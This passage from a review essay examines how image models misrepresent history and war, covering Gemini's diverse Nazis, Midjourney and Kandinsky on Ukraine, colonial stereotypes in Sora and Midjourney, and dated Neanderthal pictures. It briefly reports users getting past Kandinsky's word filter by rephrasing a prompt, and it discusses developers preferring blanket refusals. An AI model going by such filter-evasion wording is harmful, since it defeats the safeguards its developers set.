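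De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić accept this limit in their own work. They present historical plausibility as one way to evaluate a picture, alongside cultural sensitivity, aesthetic quality and faithfulness to the prompt, rather than as the standard that models should meet.

Google's tuning makes sense for the cook, because an instruction to vary the people is a reasonable remedy for a model that draws the same kind of person every time. Google's mistake was to let that instruction apply to the Nazi soldier too. The pope is a harder case. A female pope contradicts the historical record but still fits the prompt "a pope", which gives no date and doesn't specify a real pope.

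### The dispute over accuracy

Conservative commentators treated the pictures as proof of political bias at Google. Douthat (2024), in *Should We Fear the Woke A.I.?*, added ancient Romans and couples in 1820s Germany to the list of failures. The Daily Signal's *Google's Woke Gemini AI Underscores Threat of Big Tech Information Gatekeepers* complained of a double standard because a request for "diverse" Zulu warriors produced only Black people. Stratechery, a technology newsletter, objected mainly to Google's willingness to alter information to avoid criticism.

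The case for accuracy doesn't depend on those politics, though. Robertson objected to the images of senators because they hide a real history of discrimination. Someone who saw women of colour in a picture of the 19th-century Senate wouldn't guess that the country had kept them out.

The most radical reply comes from *Vantablack. Generative AI as premonition* (2025), an essay on the generated popes. It argues that accuracy is the wrong test because image models only recombine patterns in their data. By this reasoning, a kindly old white pope would have been no more historically accurate than the female one, and viewers can only judge whether they like such pictures. The essay also points out that researchers, particularly women of colour, had complained about biased AI for years, but that the subject reached the mainstream only when white men felt discriminated against.

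The first argument goes too far. A painted reconstruction in a museum isn't a record of an event either, but it can still be wrong, for example by giving a Roman soldier the wrong helmet. A generated picture can likewise be accurate or inaccurate about who fought in 1943, even though it is worthless as evidence of what happened. The complaint about selective outrage may well be fair, but the critics' inconsistency doesn't make the images any more accurate.

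The essay concedes to the critics that nobody had authorised Google's managers and engineers to decide which biases to correct. It adds that leaving the data alone would also be a political choice, because the data perpetuate past exclusions. Margaret Mitchell, who founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team until the company fired her, took a different view in Time, blaming the failure on Google's inexpert approach to AI ethics rather than on too much concern for it.

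Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told Kleinman that there was "no single answer to what the outputs should be", and suggested that systems could ask users how diverse a picture should be. That would work better for a picture of a cook than for one of a Nazi soldier. The Atlantic's *The Deeper Problem With Google's Racially Diverse Nazis* asked whether there is a right way to generate fake Nazis at all. An accurate fake could even do more harm, since people are more likely to mistake it for a wartime photograph.

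### When viewers accept diversity

There is some evidence that varied pictures are beneficial when a request is open-ended and about the present. In the experiments in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024), participants saw six generated pictures and then answered a question. Those who saw a mixed set, such as one with equal numbers of men and women, gave less biased answers than people who had seen no pictures. These experiments do not show that varied pictures of the past would have the same effect.

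For *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*, Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked 29 students at one American university to build a collage of ten generated pictures on a subject such as the Second World War, and to improve it with several tools. One tool imitated Gemini by specifying an ancestry and a gender for every person in the prompt. Another searched Wikipedia for disputed aspects of the subject and offered several interpretations, each with a reason and a source. Both of these tools used the same image model, FLUX.1 Schnell.

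The students replaced an average of 1.7 pictures with ones from the Gemini-style tool and 3.1 with ones from the Wikipedia tool. They often rejected the Gemini-style pictures as inaccurate. One said that those of the Chinese Communist Revolution looked as if "modern people were slapped into the wrong time period". Another resisted racially diverse signers of the Declaration of Independence, but changed their mind after the Wikipedia tool presented Haiti's declaration. A third hesitated to include women of colour in a collage about women's suffrage, until an interpretation described the organisations that Black suffragists had led.

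Shaw and colleagues conclude that viewers accept diversity when it comes with real context, and that it need not conflict with accuracy. However, unlike the other tool, the Wikipedia tool both explained its pictures and tended to suggest people who had really been there, so the students may have responded to the truth of the examples as much as to the explanations. Testing a third tool that openly explained that its people were invented would help separate the two effects.

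The musical *Hamilton*, which Shaw and colleagues mention, comes close to that missing case. Actors of colour play the Founding Fathers, and audiences love it. But audiences know the casting is deliberate, whereas Gemini's users asked for a soldier and received an altered one without explanation.

Showing users the rewritten prompt would be a first step. Google Cloud's developer documentation describes a prompt rewriter that adds detail and is on by default in versions of Imagen 3 and 4. The software returns the rewritten prompt only if the original had fewer than 30 words.

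## The war in Ukraine as drawn by an American and a Russian model

AI-generated images of a war still in the news depend partly on what developers permit, which may differ between countries. *Generic visuality of war?* (Makhortykh and Bareikytė, 2025) compared how an American model, Midjourney, and a Russian one, Kandinsky, depicted the war that Russia began against Ukraine in 2014. Kandinsky comes from Sber, a bank majority-owned by the Russian state.

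In the first two weeks of March 2024, they gave both models prompts such as "Generate a professional photo of the city of Avdiivka under attack by Russia". They varied the city, whether it was under attack, occupied or liberated, and whether Russia or NATO was responsible. The cities ranged from Mariupol and Bakhmut, which the war had largely destroyed, to Lviv and Lutsk, which it had damaged relatively little. They report using 41 cities, which makes 246 prompts per model, though their appendix lists 40.

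The NATO prompts describe events that never happened. Makhortykh and Bareikytė included them because Russian disinformation portrays NATO as attacking Ukraine, and such claims could have reached the models' training data.

They coded the pictures by hand, but do not say which version of either model they used, how many pictures they coded, or how often two coders would have agreed. The results also cover only the versions available at the time. www1.ru's *Now speaks Russian* (2025) describes a later version of Kandinsky that learned Cyrillic lettering from more than 10 million images, and Midjourney has also released new versions.

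### What Kandinsky refused to draw

Midjourney produced pictures for every prompt, while Kandinsky refused 49% of them. Makhortykh and Bareikytė had planned to include Ukraine as a third party, but dropped it because Kandinsky rejected prompts containing the word "Ukraine". Including those prompts would have raised Kandinsky's refusal rate to about two thirds.

Kandinsky's refusals don't follow a clear political pattern. It rejected every prompt about a Russian attack and, by a rough calculation, 39% of the rest. It drew some attacks by NATO, but it also rejected some prompts about cities "liberated by Russia", which is the Kremlin's wording, and accepted some about cities "occupied by Russia", a phrase that may be illegal under Russia's law against defaming its army.

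A filter that reacts to particular words could produce this pattern, and Kandinsky seems to have had one a year earlier. Reuters' *Zombie alert* (2023) reported that the Russian lawmaker Sergei Mironov complained in April 2023 that Kandinsky consistently produced negative images of Russia. The Insider reported that the prompt "I am a Z-patriot", a declaration of support for the invasion, had returned something like a zombie, and that "I love Donbas" had returned the colours of the Ukrainian flag.

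The developers tightened the filter as soon as the complaint became public. Prompts for a naked Vladimir Putin began to return meadows of flowers, but users could still get the picture by describing it without the word "naked". Kandinsky also still drew the Russian flag wrong, which had been one of Mironov's main complaints. The Insider found that it got the French and Italian flags wrong too, so Mironov had probably mistaken a general weakness for hostility to Russia.

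For a Russian developer, refusing is safer than drawing the wrong thing. Respublica quotes an executive at Yandex, another Russian technology company, who said that avoiding an answer was the best option for its chatbot because a bad answer would probably get it banned.

American products also refuse prompts. *Memory of the multitude and representation in AI-generated images of war* (Laba, Roman and Parmelee, 2025) reports how three systems responded to 23 prompts about the war on 29 August 2024. Adobe Firefly rejected more than half of them, even "Depict a scene from the Russia-Ukraine war". Midjourney rejected all the prompts about Putin and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, except one that asked for Zelensky from a Ukrainian perspective. Stable Diffusion rejected none of the 23 prompts.

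Dubow (2023), in *Why Putin’s Faith in Russia’s ‘Homegrown Midjourney’ Is Misplaced*, tried the Russian phrase for "special military operation", the Kremlin's name for the invasion, as a prompt. ChatGPT and Yandex's image model, Shedevrum, refused to draw it, while Kandinsky returned a generic modern soldier. The pictures a user can get therefore depend on the company and the wording as well as the country.

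Refusals also make it harder to compare the images the models did produce. Midjourney showed combat mainly when the prompt mentioned an attack, and Kandinsky rejected those prompts most often. Kandinsky's output would therefore have contained less combat even if both models drew attacks the same way. This probably explains only part of the difference, since combat was also uncommon in Kandinsky's images of NATO attacks.

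### Intact cities and invented mountains

Ruins were the most common element in both models' pictures. They made up more than 70% of the elements that Makhortykh and Bareikytė coded in Kandinsky's pictures, where religious symbols, usually Orthodox churches, came second. In Midjourney's pictures, combat came second and living people third. Midjourney also drew more tanks, helicopters and body armour than Kandinsky, and it drew more military machines when the prompt named NATO.

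But Makhortykh and Bareikytė found no destruction in Midjourney's pictures of destroyed cities under Russian occupation. The war had destroyed Popasna, a town in eastern Ukraine that Russia then occupied. When the prompt was for Popasna "occupied by Russia", Midjourney drew an attractive, intact place with Orthodox churches. It did much the same for Mariupol.

The wording of the prompt may explain this. Captions that mention an attack often accompany pictures of smoke and explosions, but there is no such obvious image for "occupied". "Russia" and "city" together probably lead the model to draw churches with onion domes. Popasna is a small town, so the training data may contain too few pictures of it to outweigh these associations.

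Makhortykh and Bareikytė interpret the churches as a stereotype of Russia. This is plausible for Midjourney, which drew more of them when the prompt described Russian occupation or liberation. But Ukraine is largely Orthodox too, so the factual error is the missing damage rather than the churches themselves.

Midjourney also drew snow-capped mountains behind cities in southern Ukraine, where there are none. This is one of the clearest errors of place in these studies, because anyone can check it against a map. Makhortykh and Bareikytė don't report how often it happened, and they leave a systematic search for invented landscapes to later research.

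The pictures of a NATO occupation are false in a different way, because the prompt itself described something that never happened. Midjourney also drew Russian occupations of Kyiv, Lviv and Kharkiv, which never happened either. Such a picture could be harmless on the cover of a novel, but someone who saw it without the prompt could mistake it for evidence of a real event.

Refusals could in principle prevent this, but Kandinsky's did not separate true events from false ones. It refused to draw any Russian attack on a Ukrainian city, although many had taken place, but drew some imaginary attacks by NATO. Someone who relied on it for pictures of the war could have seen NATO attacking Ukraine but never Russia doing so.

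### Viewpoint and light

Both models mostly showed cities from above, as if from a drone. Kandinsky almost always did so, while more than 30% of Midjourney's pictures showed them from street level. Makhortykh and Bareikytė suggest that the models learned this from drone footage of the war. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain why Midjourney tended to show Russian occupations from above and imaginary NATO occupations from the ground.

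The prompts' wording is a simpler explanation for the general pattern. Every prompt included the phrase "a professional photo of the city", and photographers often shoot from a height to show a whole city, in peacetime too.

The two models differed more in their use of light. Kandinsky's pictures were usually overcast and grey, while Midjourney's tended to be colourful and well lit, and a few even combined sunlight with a night scene. Makhortykh and Bareikytė argue that Kandinsky's gloom reinforces an old image of Eastern Europe as backward, and that Midjourney's sunshine can make war-damaged cities look as if they are thriving.

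Testing whether the light is related to the war would require pictures of the same cities at peace. If Kandinsky also draws a peaceful Lviv in grey, grey is its default style. But a default style can't fully explain the light, because the light changed with the prompt. Midjourney's pictures of Russian attacks were mostly gloomy, and Kandinsky's were sunnier when the prompt described a Russian occupation of a city that had escaped both occupation and serious damage.

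### Soldiers, civilians and the dead

Few of the pictures in Makhortykh and Bareikytė's study contained people, and hardly any showed the dead or wounded. Kandinsky generated the few bodies that appeared, in response to prompts about occupation. Makhortykh and Bareikytė conclude that the victims and perpetrators of the violence remain largely invisible.

The lack of people in the other study's images is probably due to its prompts, which asked for photos of cities. Laba and colleagues asked for scenes of the war, the resilience of Ukrainians or Russians, and the two presidents, and 156 of their 200 pictures contained people. Midjourney drew few people for the other study, but when the prompt was simply to depict a scene from the war, three of its four images showed active combat.

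Soldiers appeared in 103 of the 156 pictures with people. Most were adult men, conventionally handsome and stoic. Children and refugees rarely appeared, and nearly all the destruction shown was in cities, although the war has also devastated the countryside. The dead and injured were missing here too, so this result doesn't depend on one style of prompt.

Some pictures also got the period wrong. When the prompts asked for a book cover or a film poster about the war, Midjourney in particular gave some soldiers the epaulettes, sashes and high-collared coats of 19th-century officers. This may be because many novels and films about Russia at war are set in that century. Midjourney can have made only about eight of these covers and posters, because each prompt normally produced four pictures.

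In a trial with 35 pictures, two coders agreed almost perfectly on whether people were present (a kappa of at least 0.81), but only moderately on emotional tone and viewpoint (between 0.41 and 0.60). The finding that 43.5% of the pictures were sombre is therefore less certain than the count of people. Laba and colleagues identify their Stable Diffusion model as "DPM++ 2M Karras", but this is a method for removing noise during generation and works with many versions, so which model they used is unclear.

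Several things could explain why the dead are missing from the images. No one asked for casualties in any of the prompts that Laba and colleagues quote. Midjourney told users in its guidelines to avoid shocking content, and The Insider reported in 2023 that the company banned people for requesting images of violence or its consequences. Developers may also have removed such pictures from the training data. Laba and colleagues point out that outsiders can't tell whether a company blocks a prompt, changes the generation or deletes the result.

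Viewers noticed the same omission in "All Eyes on Rafah", a generated picture of tents spelling out those words, which became one of the most widely shared images of the war in Gaza in 2024. Laba and colleagues report that critics accused it of hiding the death and destruction that journalists were risking their lives to document.

### What newspapers show

Laba and colleagues contrast these sanitised pictures with war photography, which often shows the dead and injured. However, the earlier research they review suggests that news photographs of Ukraine are narrow in some of the same ways. One study, by Young and Omosun, counted how often rubble formed the backdrop:

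| Pictures of the war in Ukraine | Share showing rubble or destruction |
|---|---|
| The Guardian | 42% |
| The New York Times | 33% |
| Ukrainian news outlet | 14% |
| Russian news outlet | 2% |
| Generated pictures, Laba and colleagues | 35.5% |

The categories don't match exactly, but the generated pictures show destruction about as often as the two Western newspapers do. If the models were trained largely on Western news, their emphasis on ruins may accurately reflect that coverage.

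Kandinsky's images of ruins don't match the Russian outlet's coverage. *Perspectives of invasion* (Yaroshenko, 2025), which appears to describe the same study, based on 446 articles from the first year of the full-scale invasion, reports that the Russian outlet concentrated on political leaders. Kandinsky had Russian restrictions, but its pictures suggest that much of its visual material came from elsewhere. Dubow likewise found that Russian models were only slightly more likely to follow Russian interpretations than Western ones, which he attributes to the number of images with English captions in their training data.

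Newspapers seldom show the dead and injured of this war either. Another study in the review found them in 1% to 2% of pictures on Russian and Ukrainian news sites. Young and Omosun found injured Ukrainian civilians in fewer than 3% of The New York Times's photographs and in none of The Guardian's. At 1% to 2%, a set of 200 pictures would include two to four showing the dead or injured, so their near absence from the generated pictures is close to normal for news pictures of this war.

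Coverage of some other wars has been more graphic. In British newspapers, 23% to 30% of photographs of the 2006 war between Israel and Lebanon counted as graphic, although that category included mourners and covered bodies. A model that never showed the dead would therefore misrepresent coverage of that war more than coverage of Ukraine.

For *Ethical Principles in the Portrayal of Death and Suffering*, Raippalinna, Mononen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 Finnish photographers who had worked in Ukraine. Several thought that the conventions on showing violence were too strict and distorted the public's idea of the war. A historian or a court may still find a photograph that an editor rejected in an archive, but there is no such record when a model leaves the dead out of an image.

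### Do all wars look alike?

Critics often say that image models homogenise war. This could mean that one prompt keeps producing the same picture, that different models draw a war in the same way, or that different wars look alike. The evidence for each of these claims is quite different.

There is good evidence, at least for one model, that pictures generated from the same prompt closely resemble each other. For *Pixels of Prejudice*, Elhosary (2025) used DALL·E 3 in August 2024 to generate four pictures for each of 300 prompts on seven news topics. The four were almost always nearly identical in who they showed and how they were composed, so the effective sample is closer to 300 independent observations than 1,200.

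The evidence gives little support to the second version of the claim. Midjourney's and Kandinsky's images both had ruins and high viewpoints, but differed in light, combat and military equipment. The Western systems also differed from one another. Laba and colleagues found that Midjourney tended to show dramatic conflict, Firefly peaceful scenes with Ukrainian flags, and Stable Diffusion generic soldiers and, in some cases, maps.

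The closest evidence on other wars comes from Theodosiou, Papa and Markou (2026). *Visualizing conflict* used the captions of 28 news photographs of the Israel-Hamas war, from The Guardian and Al Jazeera, as prompts for DALL·E and DeepAI, an online image generator. It analysed only 20 of the 56 resulting pictures, the ten from each tool that 178 journalism students rated highest for realism, aesthetics and impact.

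Theodosiou and colleagues report that the pictures focus on civilians, especially mothers and children, and leave out both warring parties. They suggest that training data and safety rules explain this, but the captions explain most of it. The 20 pictures came from 15 captions, none of which has a soldier or fighter as its subject and four of which are about babies or a mother with her children. The models drew what news editors had chosen to describe. Choosing the most moving pictures for analysis probably strengthened the pattern.

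The finding about place is stronger because many of the captions named a place. Theodosiou and colleagues judged that the settings could be almost anywhere in the Middle East, even though signs in two of the pictures identified buildings in Gaza. They also listed both tools' versions of a caption about a woman walking past the site where a rocket had landed in Tel Aviv among the pictures of people walking through ruins. This suggests the tools may have made an Israeli city look like Gaza, though a rocket can also leave rubble in a single street.

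Testing the claim requires giving one model the same prompt for several wars, which none of these studies did. A researcher could ask for images of a city under attack in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan, and see whether viewers can tell them apart. Viewers would also have to try this with news photographs, because even a real picture of a collapsed block of flats may give few clues to its country.

### Active protesters and passive victims

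Elhosary's seven topics included protest, refugees, terrorism and the war in Gaza. Two kinds of coding bear on the theme of a picture: whether it showed people in a positive light (strong or hopeful, for example) or a negative one (helpless or vulnerable), and whether they were acting or being acted upon. The counts convert to these percentages:

| Topic | Positive | Negative | Neutral | People active |
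|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social movements | 85% | 13% | 2% | 93% |
| Refugee crisis | 0% | 59% | 41% | 3% |
| Terrorism | 0% | 91% | 9% | 64% |
| Gaza war | 0% | 86% | 14% | 11% |

In the images, protesters look determined, while people in Gaza look helpless. Some of this contrast comes from the prompts. Those about protests included "Activist" and "Group of protestors chanting in rally", while those about Gaza included "Israeli hostage" and "Family sheltering from bombs in Gaza", and we wouldn't expect a hostage to look hopeful and in control. But other Gaza prompts asked for soldiers and militants, so the images on that topic did not have to show people as so passive.

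The figures also don't show what DALL·E 3 does by default, because the published totals combine the original prompts with counter-prompts. Elhosary wrote the counter-prompts, 230 of the 300 prompts, after seeing earlier pictures, either to correct a stereotype or to explore an alternative.

In images of protests, men usually led while women stood in the background with signs. Elhosary also found that protests outside the West looked more chaotic, but elsewhere describes their settings as only "slightly more tense".

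Image models can give the same protest opposite themes. In December 2023, Dubow asked several models to draw Euromaidan, the protests in Kyiv in 2013 and 2014. DALL·E 3 drew a large, peaceful crowd in winter, Midjourney drew chaos and desolation, and Kandinsky drew an elderly woman in a war zone beneath EU flags. Dubow points out that the publicly available sample of Midjourney's training pictures concentrated on the violent climax rather than the months of rallies before it. The peaceful crowd and the violence each reflect part of the event. He tried each prompt only five times and chose representative results, so the images illustrate the differences between the models but do not measure them.

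In Elhosary's comparison of refugees, the prompt "Syrian refugee crisis" produced an image of an unkempt man holding a child in a dusty place, while "Ukrainian refugee crisis" produced a mother in a clean, orderly scene. The difference in dignity looks like a stereotype, but the difference in sex may partly reflect the facts, because Ukraine barred most men of military age from leaving after the 2022 invasion.

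### Trying to correct the pictures

Counter-prompts helped in some cases, and specific details worked best. For example, "Frustrated Middle Eastern shoppers in casual attire looking at empty shelves in a supermarket" avoided the traditional dress that DALL·E 3 otherwise tended to add. The word "resilient" made desperate refugees in a boat look determined, while "happy" made people in hardship look absurdly cheerful. Adding "ensuring diversity and inclusion" varied the people, but sometimes only superficially, through stereotyped costumes.

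Other stereotypes were harder to remove. It took several attempts to get rid of the red-and-white keffiyeh, a traditional headscarf, in pictures of Arab protesters. A prompt for refugee women fleeing in a small boat produced women sitting passively while men rowed. Elhosary also tried repeatedly to get a picture of hostages with no guns in it, but DALL·E 3 at most pointed the gun downwards. If the prompts mentioned guns to exclude them, the word may have kept the guns in the picture.

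Elhosary didn't measure how often counter-prompts worked, and acknowledges that the design didn't allow a systematic comparison with neutral prompts. Elhosary also aimed for balance, which isn't the same as accuracy. An image of a hostage with no gun in sight is less stereotyped, but hostages do have armed captors. Making every refugee look resilient would replace one theme with another, without evidence of how the refugees in a particular boat looked.

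A more specific prompt is not always enough. Makhortykh and Bareikytė's prompts named the city, what had happened to it and who had done it, but Midjourney still drew Popasna undamaged.

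## New Zealand, Scandinavia and colonised peoples in generated images

Generated images of New Zealand in the 1700s are harder to fault than Midjourney's image of an undamaged Popasna, because there are photographs of Popasna to compare with but none of New Zealand from that time. An image of New Zealand may contain nothing impossible and still show the country only as European settlers liked to imagine it.

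### An empty valley in New Zealand

Hellmann (2025), in *Historical images made with AI recycle colonial stereotypes and bias*, tested how Sora, an OpenAI model known mainly for video, depicts New Zealand from the 1700s to the 1860s. He kept the prompts open-ended so that Sora had to fill in the scene, and interpreted the results by comparing them with colonial paintings and photographs. He doesn't say how many pictures he generated, but reports that the same prompt produced nearly identical pictures every time.

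For "New Zealand in the 1700s", Sora generated a steep forested valley in golden light, with a few Māori as ornamental details. The image showed no food gardens or pā, the fortified settlements that Māori built. Hellmann links the scene to 19th-century colonial painters such as John Gully, whose pristine landscapes made the country look unclaimed and so helped justify colonisation.

Sora produced a sepia studio portrait of a dignified man in a cloak for the prompt "a Māori in the 1860s". Hellmann compares it to cartes de visite, small portrait cards for which European photographers often supplied the props. Māori communities spent much of that decade resisting British forces that were trying to confiscate their land, but the portrait shows no sign of the war. Captain Cook appears as a calm civiliser. Scimex's *Colonial bias found in AI-generated images of Aotearoa* describes the overall impression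 as one of peaceful, consensual colonisation.

Both pictures are plausible, unlike one of a laptop in the 1930s, because New Zealand did have forested valleys and Māori did sit for studio portraits. The problem is that Sora keeps generating the same scenes, and someone who sees only empty valleys will conclude that nobody farmed or defended the land.

As with Elhosary's near-identical pictures, repeating one prompt adds little evidence. The evidence is stronger when many different prompts lead to the same kind of scene. Another useful test would be to prompt Sora for "a Māori village in the 1700s". If the images include gardens and pā, Sora can draw them but leaves them out by default.

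Hellmann's interpretation also needs a comparison with images of settlers. The prompt "A Scottish settler in the 1860s" might well produce a sepia studio portrait too, because many portraits from that decade look like that, and a prompt for one person is unlikely to produce a battle scene. In that case, sepia would be a default style for the period. If settlers appeared at work on farms and in towns while Māori only posed in cloaks, the case for a colonial viewpoint would be much stronger.

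### Scandinavia in 1936

Stjernholm, Eriksson and Mohammadi Norén (2025), in *On the Historical Gaze of Generative AI*, studied how Stable Diffusion depicts Scandinavia in the 1930s. They tried out prompts by hand and analysed the pictures using visual semiotics, the study of what the objects, poses and settings in an image signify. According to Malmö University's *AI produces stereotypical and anachronistic images when portraying the past*, they chose 1936 because they wanted to see how the model depicted everyday life, and that year was unremarkable, unlike 1939. The university does not say how many pictures there were.

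The generated images of Scandinavia were mostly generic. A request for representative images of Sweden in 1936 produced general views of cities and countryside, and pictures of cycling in Scandinavia almost always had Norwegian mountains in the background. Stjernholm and colleagues call this an "algorithmic tourist gaze". When they asked Stable Diffusion for an image of three famous Scandinavian writers at a meeting that probably never took place, it produced one with blurred faces.

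Some of these errors take more evidence to establish than others. The prompt "women talking on the phone" produced black-and-white photographs of women in period clothing with mobile phones, and one such picture is enough to establish the mistake. Mountains in a picture of cycling in Scandinavia could be accurate, because people cycle in Norway. They are an error only if they appear in nearly every picture, since Denmark has no mountains and much of Sweden is flat. The phrase "almost always" suggests that they do, but only a count could show how far the pictures depart from a reasonable mix.

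Stable Diffusion generated a passive woman leaning against a car when prompted to show Karen Blixen, who wrote *Out of Africa*, on safari. Mohammadi Norén notes that real photographs show Blixen shooting a lion. The image is harder to call an error because the scene is plausible, but it replaces what was distinctive about her with a stock pose. To test whether her sex is the reason, a researcher could use the same wording to request images of Blixen and several male hunters of her time, then count how often each holds a rifle.

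The project behind the study, Lund University's *Modern Times 1936*, describes a collection of about 80,000 photographs from the 1930s, taken from a Scandinavian museum portal, and software that detects with about 95% accuracy whether a photograph shows men or women. Running the same software on a few thousand Stable Diffusion images would show whether women appear in them more or less often than in the photographs. Detecting factories, vehicles and cinemas proved much harder. The museums' photographs are also a selection, so the comparison would show how far the generated images differ from the archive, not from life in 1936.

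*Modern Times 1936*, the final report of the Riksbankens Jubileumsfond project, concludes that generative AI still gives poor results for historical images, films and sound. It adds that newer systems such as Google's Veo 3.1 can produce newsreels that look authentic. A newsreel that looks authentic could still contain errors of place, such as Norwegian mountains behind Copenhagen.

### Captions for photographs of "human zoos"

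The third study examined AI-generated captions of real photographs rather than generated images. Between the 1870s and the 1930s, exhibitions in Europe and the United States displayed colonised people to millions of visitors, often in mock villages and sometimes beside animals. Historians call these exhibitions human zoos. For *‘We can see a savage’*, Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues (2025) gave 100 photographs of them to Midjourney v6 in July 2024 and used its "describe" function to generate captions. The photographs show real people and events, so any error is in Midjourney's captions.

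Alenichev and colleagues collected 3,839 captions. They counted harms in the first 2,000, which were 20 for each photograph, and used the rest to look for further kinds of harm until no new ones appeared. One caption could count under several headings:

| Harm | Examples of what counted | Captions | Share of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural erasure | wrong ethnic group, clothing called "rags", a cheerful account of an exhibition | 1,090 | 54.5% |
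| Essentialism | "tribal", "traditional", invented loincloths | 832 | 41.6% |
| Othering | "exotic", "barbarians", "cavemen" | 568 | 28.4% |
| Infantilisation | adults called children, people said to be playing | 535 | 26.8% |
| Dehumanisation | people called animals or objects | 221 | 11.1% |
| Three or more of these | | 202 | 10.1% |

Some of the captions are false. A photograph from 1905 shows six people from the Congo, aged 18 to 31, whom a game hunter had forced to come to London. Midjourney captioned them as children and their kidnapper as a teacher. A 1931 photograph shows the director of the Berlin Zoo with people he had helped to kidnap from central Africa. One caption identified him as the Confederate general Robert E. Lee. Another caption described a 1958 photograph from Brussels, in which a white crowd feeds a Congolese girl across a fence, as a scene of inclusivity.

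The percentages are harder to interpret, because the categories also cover much milder wording. The examples of essentialism include the word "African", and 60 of the 100 photographs show people from Africa, so a museum's own catalogue might count as essentialist. Alenichev and colleagues write that the caption "two women walking" would be cultural erasure if the women were performing an important cultural practice. A caption can therefore count as harmful for guessing too much or for saying too little. To avoid both, Midjourney would need information about who the people were and what had happened to them, which the photograph alone often doesn't provide.

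The first author did all the coding, and the paper reports no check of whether a second person would have assigned the same labels. Alenichev and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are partly subjective, especially for infantilisation and othering. The dehumanisation figure is probably the most reliable, because recognising that a caption calls a person a monkey takes little interpretation.

The researchers chose photographs that circulate widely online because Midjourney had probably been trained on them, so the results may not hold for obscure photographs. Midjourney's filters also blocked 34 of the 134 photographs the researchers tried, and nobody knows how it would have described those.

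Alenichev and colleagues argue that the captions echo the language of the exhibitions because colonial ideas passed through newspapers, science, museums and jokes into the training data, though they admit that they can only speculate about how this happened. Some of the language could also have come directly from the pictures, because 17 of the photographs had legible captions printed on them, which Midjourney tried to read. In one of the most striking parallels, the historical and generated captions for a photograph of people from what is now Gabon, who were exhibited in Buffalo in 1901, both mention "savages" and a "butchery ritual". But Alenichev and colleagues also identify this photograph as the one where Midjourney seemed to respond to the printed caption, so it may have copied the words from the picture.

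Printed captions can't explain the results for the other 83 photographs. Poor image recognition explains some of the stranger descriptions, such as a person called "a great cucumber", but random mistakes would not produce cavemen, savages and happy children so often. Captions for photographs of white performers at the same fairs would show how much of this depends on who is in the picture. If Midjourney also called white adults children in a quarter of its captions, the infantilisation would not appear specific to colonised people.

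Alenichev and colleagues never used the captions as prompts, so their study doesn't establish what Midjourney draws. Midjourney probably links words such as "tribal" to similar pictures when it generates images, but showing that would require a separate experiment.

### Dating a picture of a Neanderthal

Old ideas can also survive in pictures of people who left no images of themselves for a model to copy. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Interpretation of the Past*, Magnani and Clindaniel (2025) asked DALL·E 3 for an "image depicting a day in the life of a neandertal, digital art". A second prompt added "based on expert knowledge of neandertal behavior". They generated 100 images with each prompt, then another 100 with each after telling DALL·E 3 not to rewrite the prompt, making 400 in all. They also had GPT-3.5 write 200 short descriptions of a Neanderthal's day.

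To estimate how dated the results were, they collected 2,063 abstracts of scholarly works that mention Neanderthals, published between 1923 and 2023. CLIP placed the pictures, the descriptions and the abstracts in one numerical space. For each type of output and each year $y$, Magnani and Clindaniel then calculated an average distance:

$$d_y = \frac{1}{N\,n_y}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{n_y}\bigl(1-\cos(G_j, A_{y,i})\bigr)$$

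Here $G_j$ is one of the $N$ generated pictures or texts, and $A_{y,i}$ is one of the $n_y$ abstracts from year $y$. The estimate was the average of the 20 years with the smallest distances. If those years were 1978 to 1997, the estimate would be 1987.5.

Magnani and Clindaniel conclude that both the pictures and GPT-3.5's descriptions reflect outdated scholarship. The pictures match scholarship from the late 1980s and early 1990s, and the descriptions match scholarship from the early 1960s.

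The method cannot support this conclusion for the pictures. Content in line with recent research is supposed to score close to 2023, but the average of the 20 most recent years is 2013.5, so no picture could score higher. The 20 years made up a quarter of the years with abstracts, so there were about 80 such years. If CLIP could not detect dates and the 20 closest years were random, the expected estimate would be about 1973 if the missing years were spread evenly, or 1983 if nearly all of them were early. Chance could move the estimate by about ten years either way. The pictures' estimate, in the late 1980s, is therefore close to what a measure that could not detect dates would give. The texts' estimate, in the early 1960s, is further from that range, so it is more convincing.

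CLIP had already performed poorly at assessing dates in TempViz. It was also trained on short captions rather than abstracts, and research topics change over the decades. Many recent abstracts are about ancient DNA, which even an accurate picture of a family around a fire can't show.

Magnani and Clindaniel compare their estimates with the dates of abstracts on similar topics and find that the estimates are older than at least three quarters of the abstracts. But this comparison counts every abstract, and scholars have published far more of them in recent decades, whereas the estimate counts each year once. So the two figures would differ even if the pictures were up to date.

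A simple test would be to run the method on pictures of known age, such as the reconstructions of Neanderthals that museums have commissioned for more than a century. If it dated both a painting from 2020 and a diorama from 1930 to around 1987, we could learn nothing about the generated pictures from its estimate.

The archaeologists' reading of the pictures is better evidence. They examined the most typical picture for each of the four versions of the prompt. The figures tended to be stooped and hairy, with brow ridges too heavy for any known Neanderthal, although the expert prompt did somewhat better when DALL·E 3 could rewrite it. Muscular males dominated all four pictures, and only one showed a child. Magnani and Clindaniel find that the bodies resemble drawings from the early 20th century more than they match current knowledge. That would date the bodies more than half a century earlier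 than the CLIP estimate does.

The objects in the pictures, however, were tens of thousands of years too modern, and included baskets, ladders, thatched roofs, and even glass and metal. Because the pictures combined these objects with an outdated idea of the body, they can't be assigned to a single date.

Four typical pictures show that these errors occur, but not how often. Magnani and Clindaniel have published all 400 pictures, so other archaeologists could count how often ladders and children appear.

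They suggest that copyright and paywalls cause the lag, because older research is easier for developers to collect. They could download only 378 full articles themselves, most of them from 1927 or earlier. But free articles became common again after about 2000, so if this explanation is right, the generated texts should reflect a mixture of very old and recent research. Averaging could hide such a mixture, since equal numbers of dates around 1925 and 2005 average to about 1965, even if nothing in the texts resembles research from 1965. Journal articles may matter little for the pictures anyway, because image models probably learn what a Neanderthal looks like from cartoons, films and photographs of museum displays.

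### How much the archive explains

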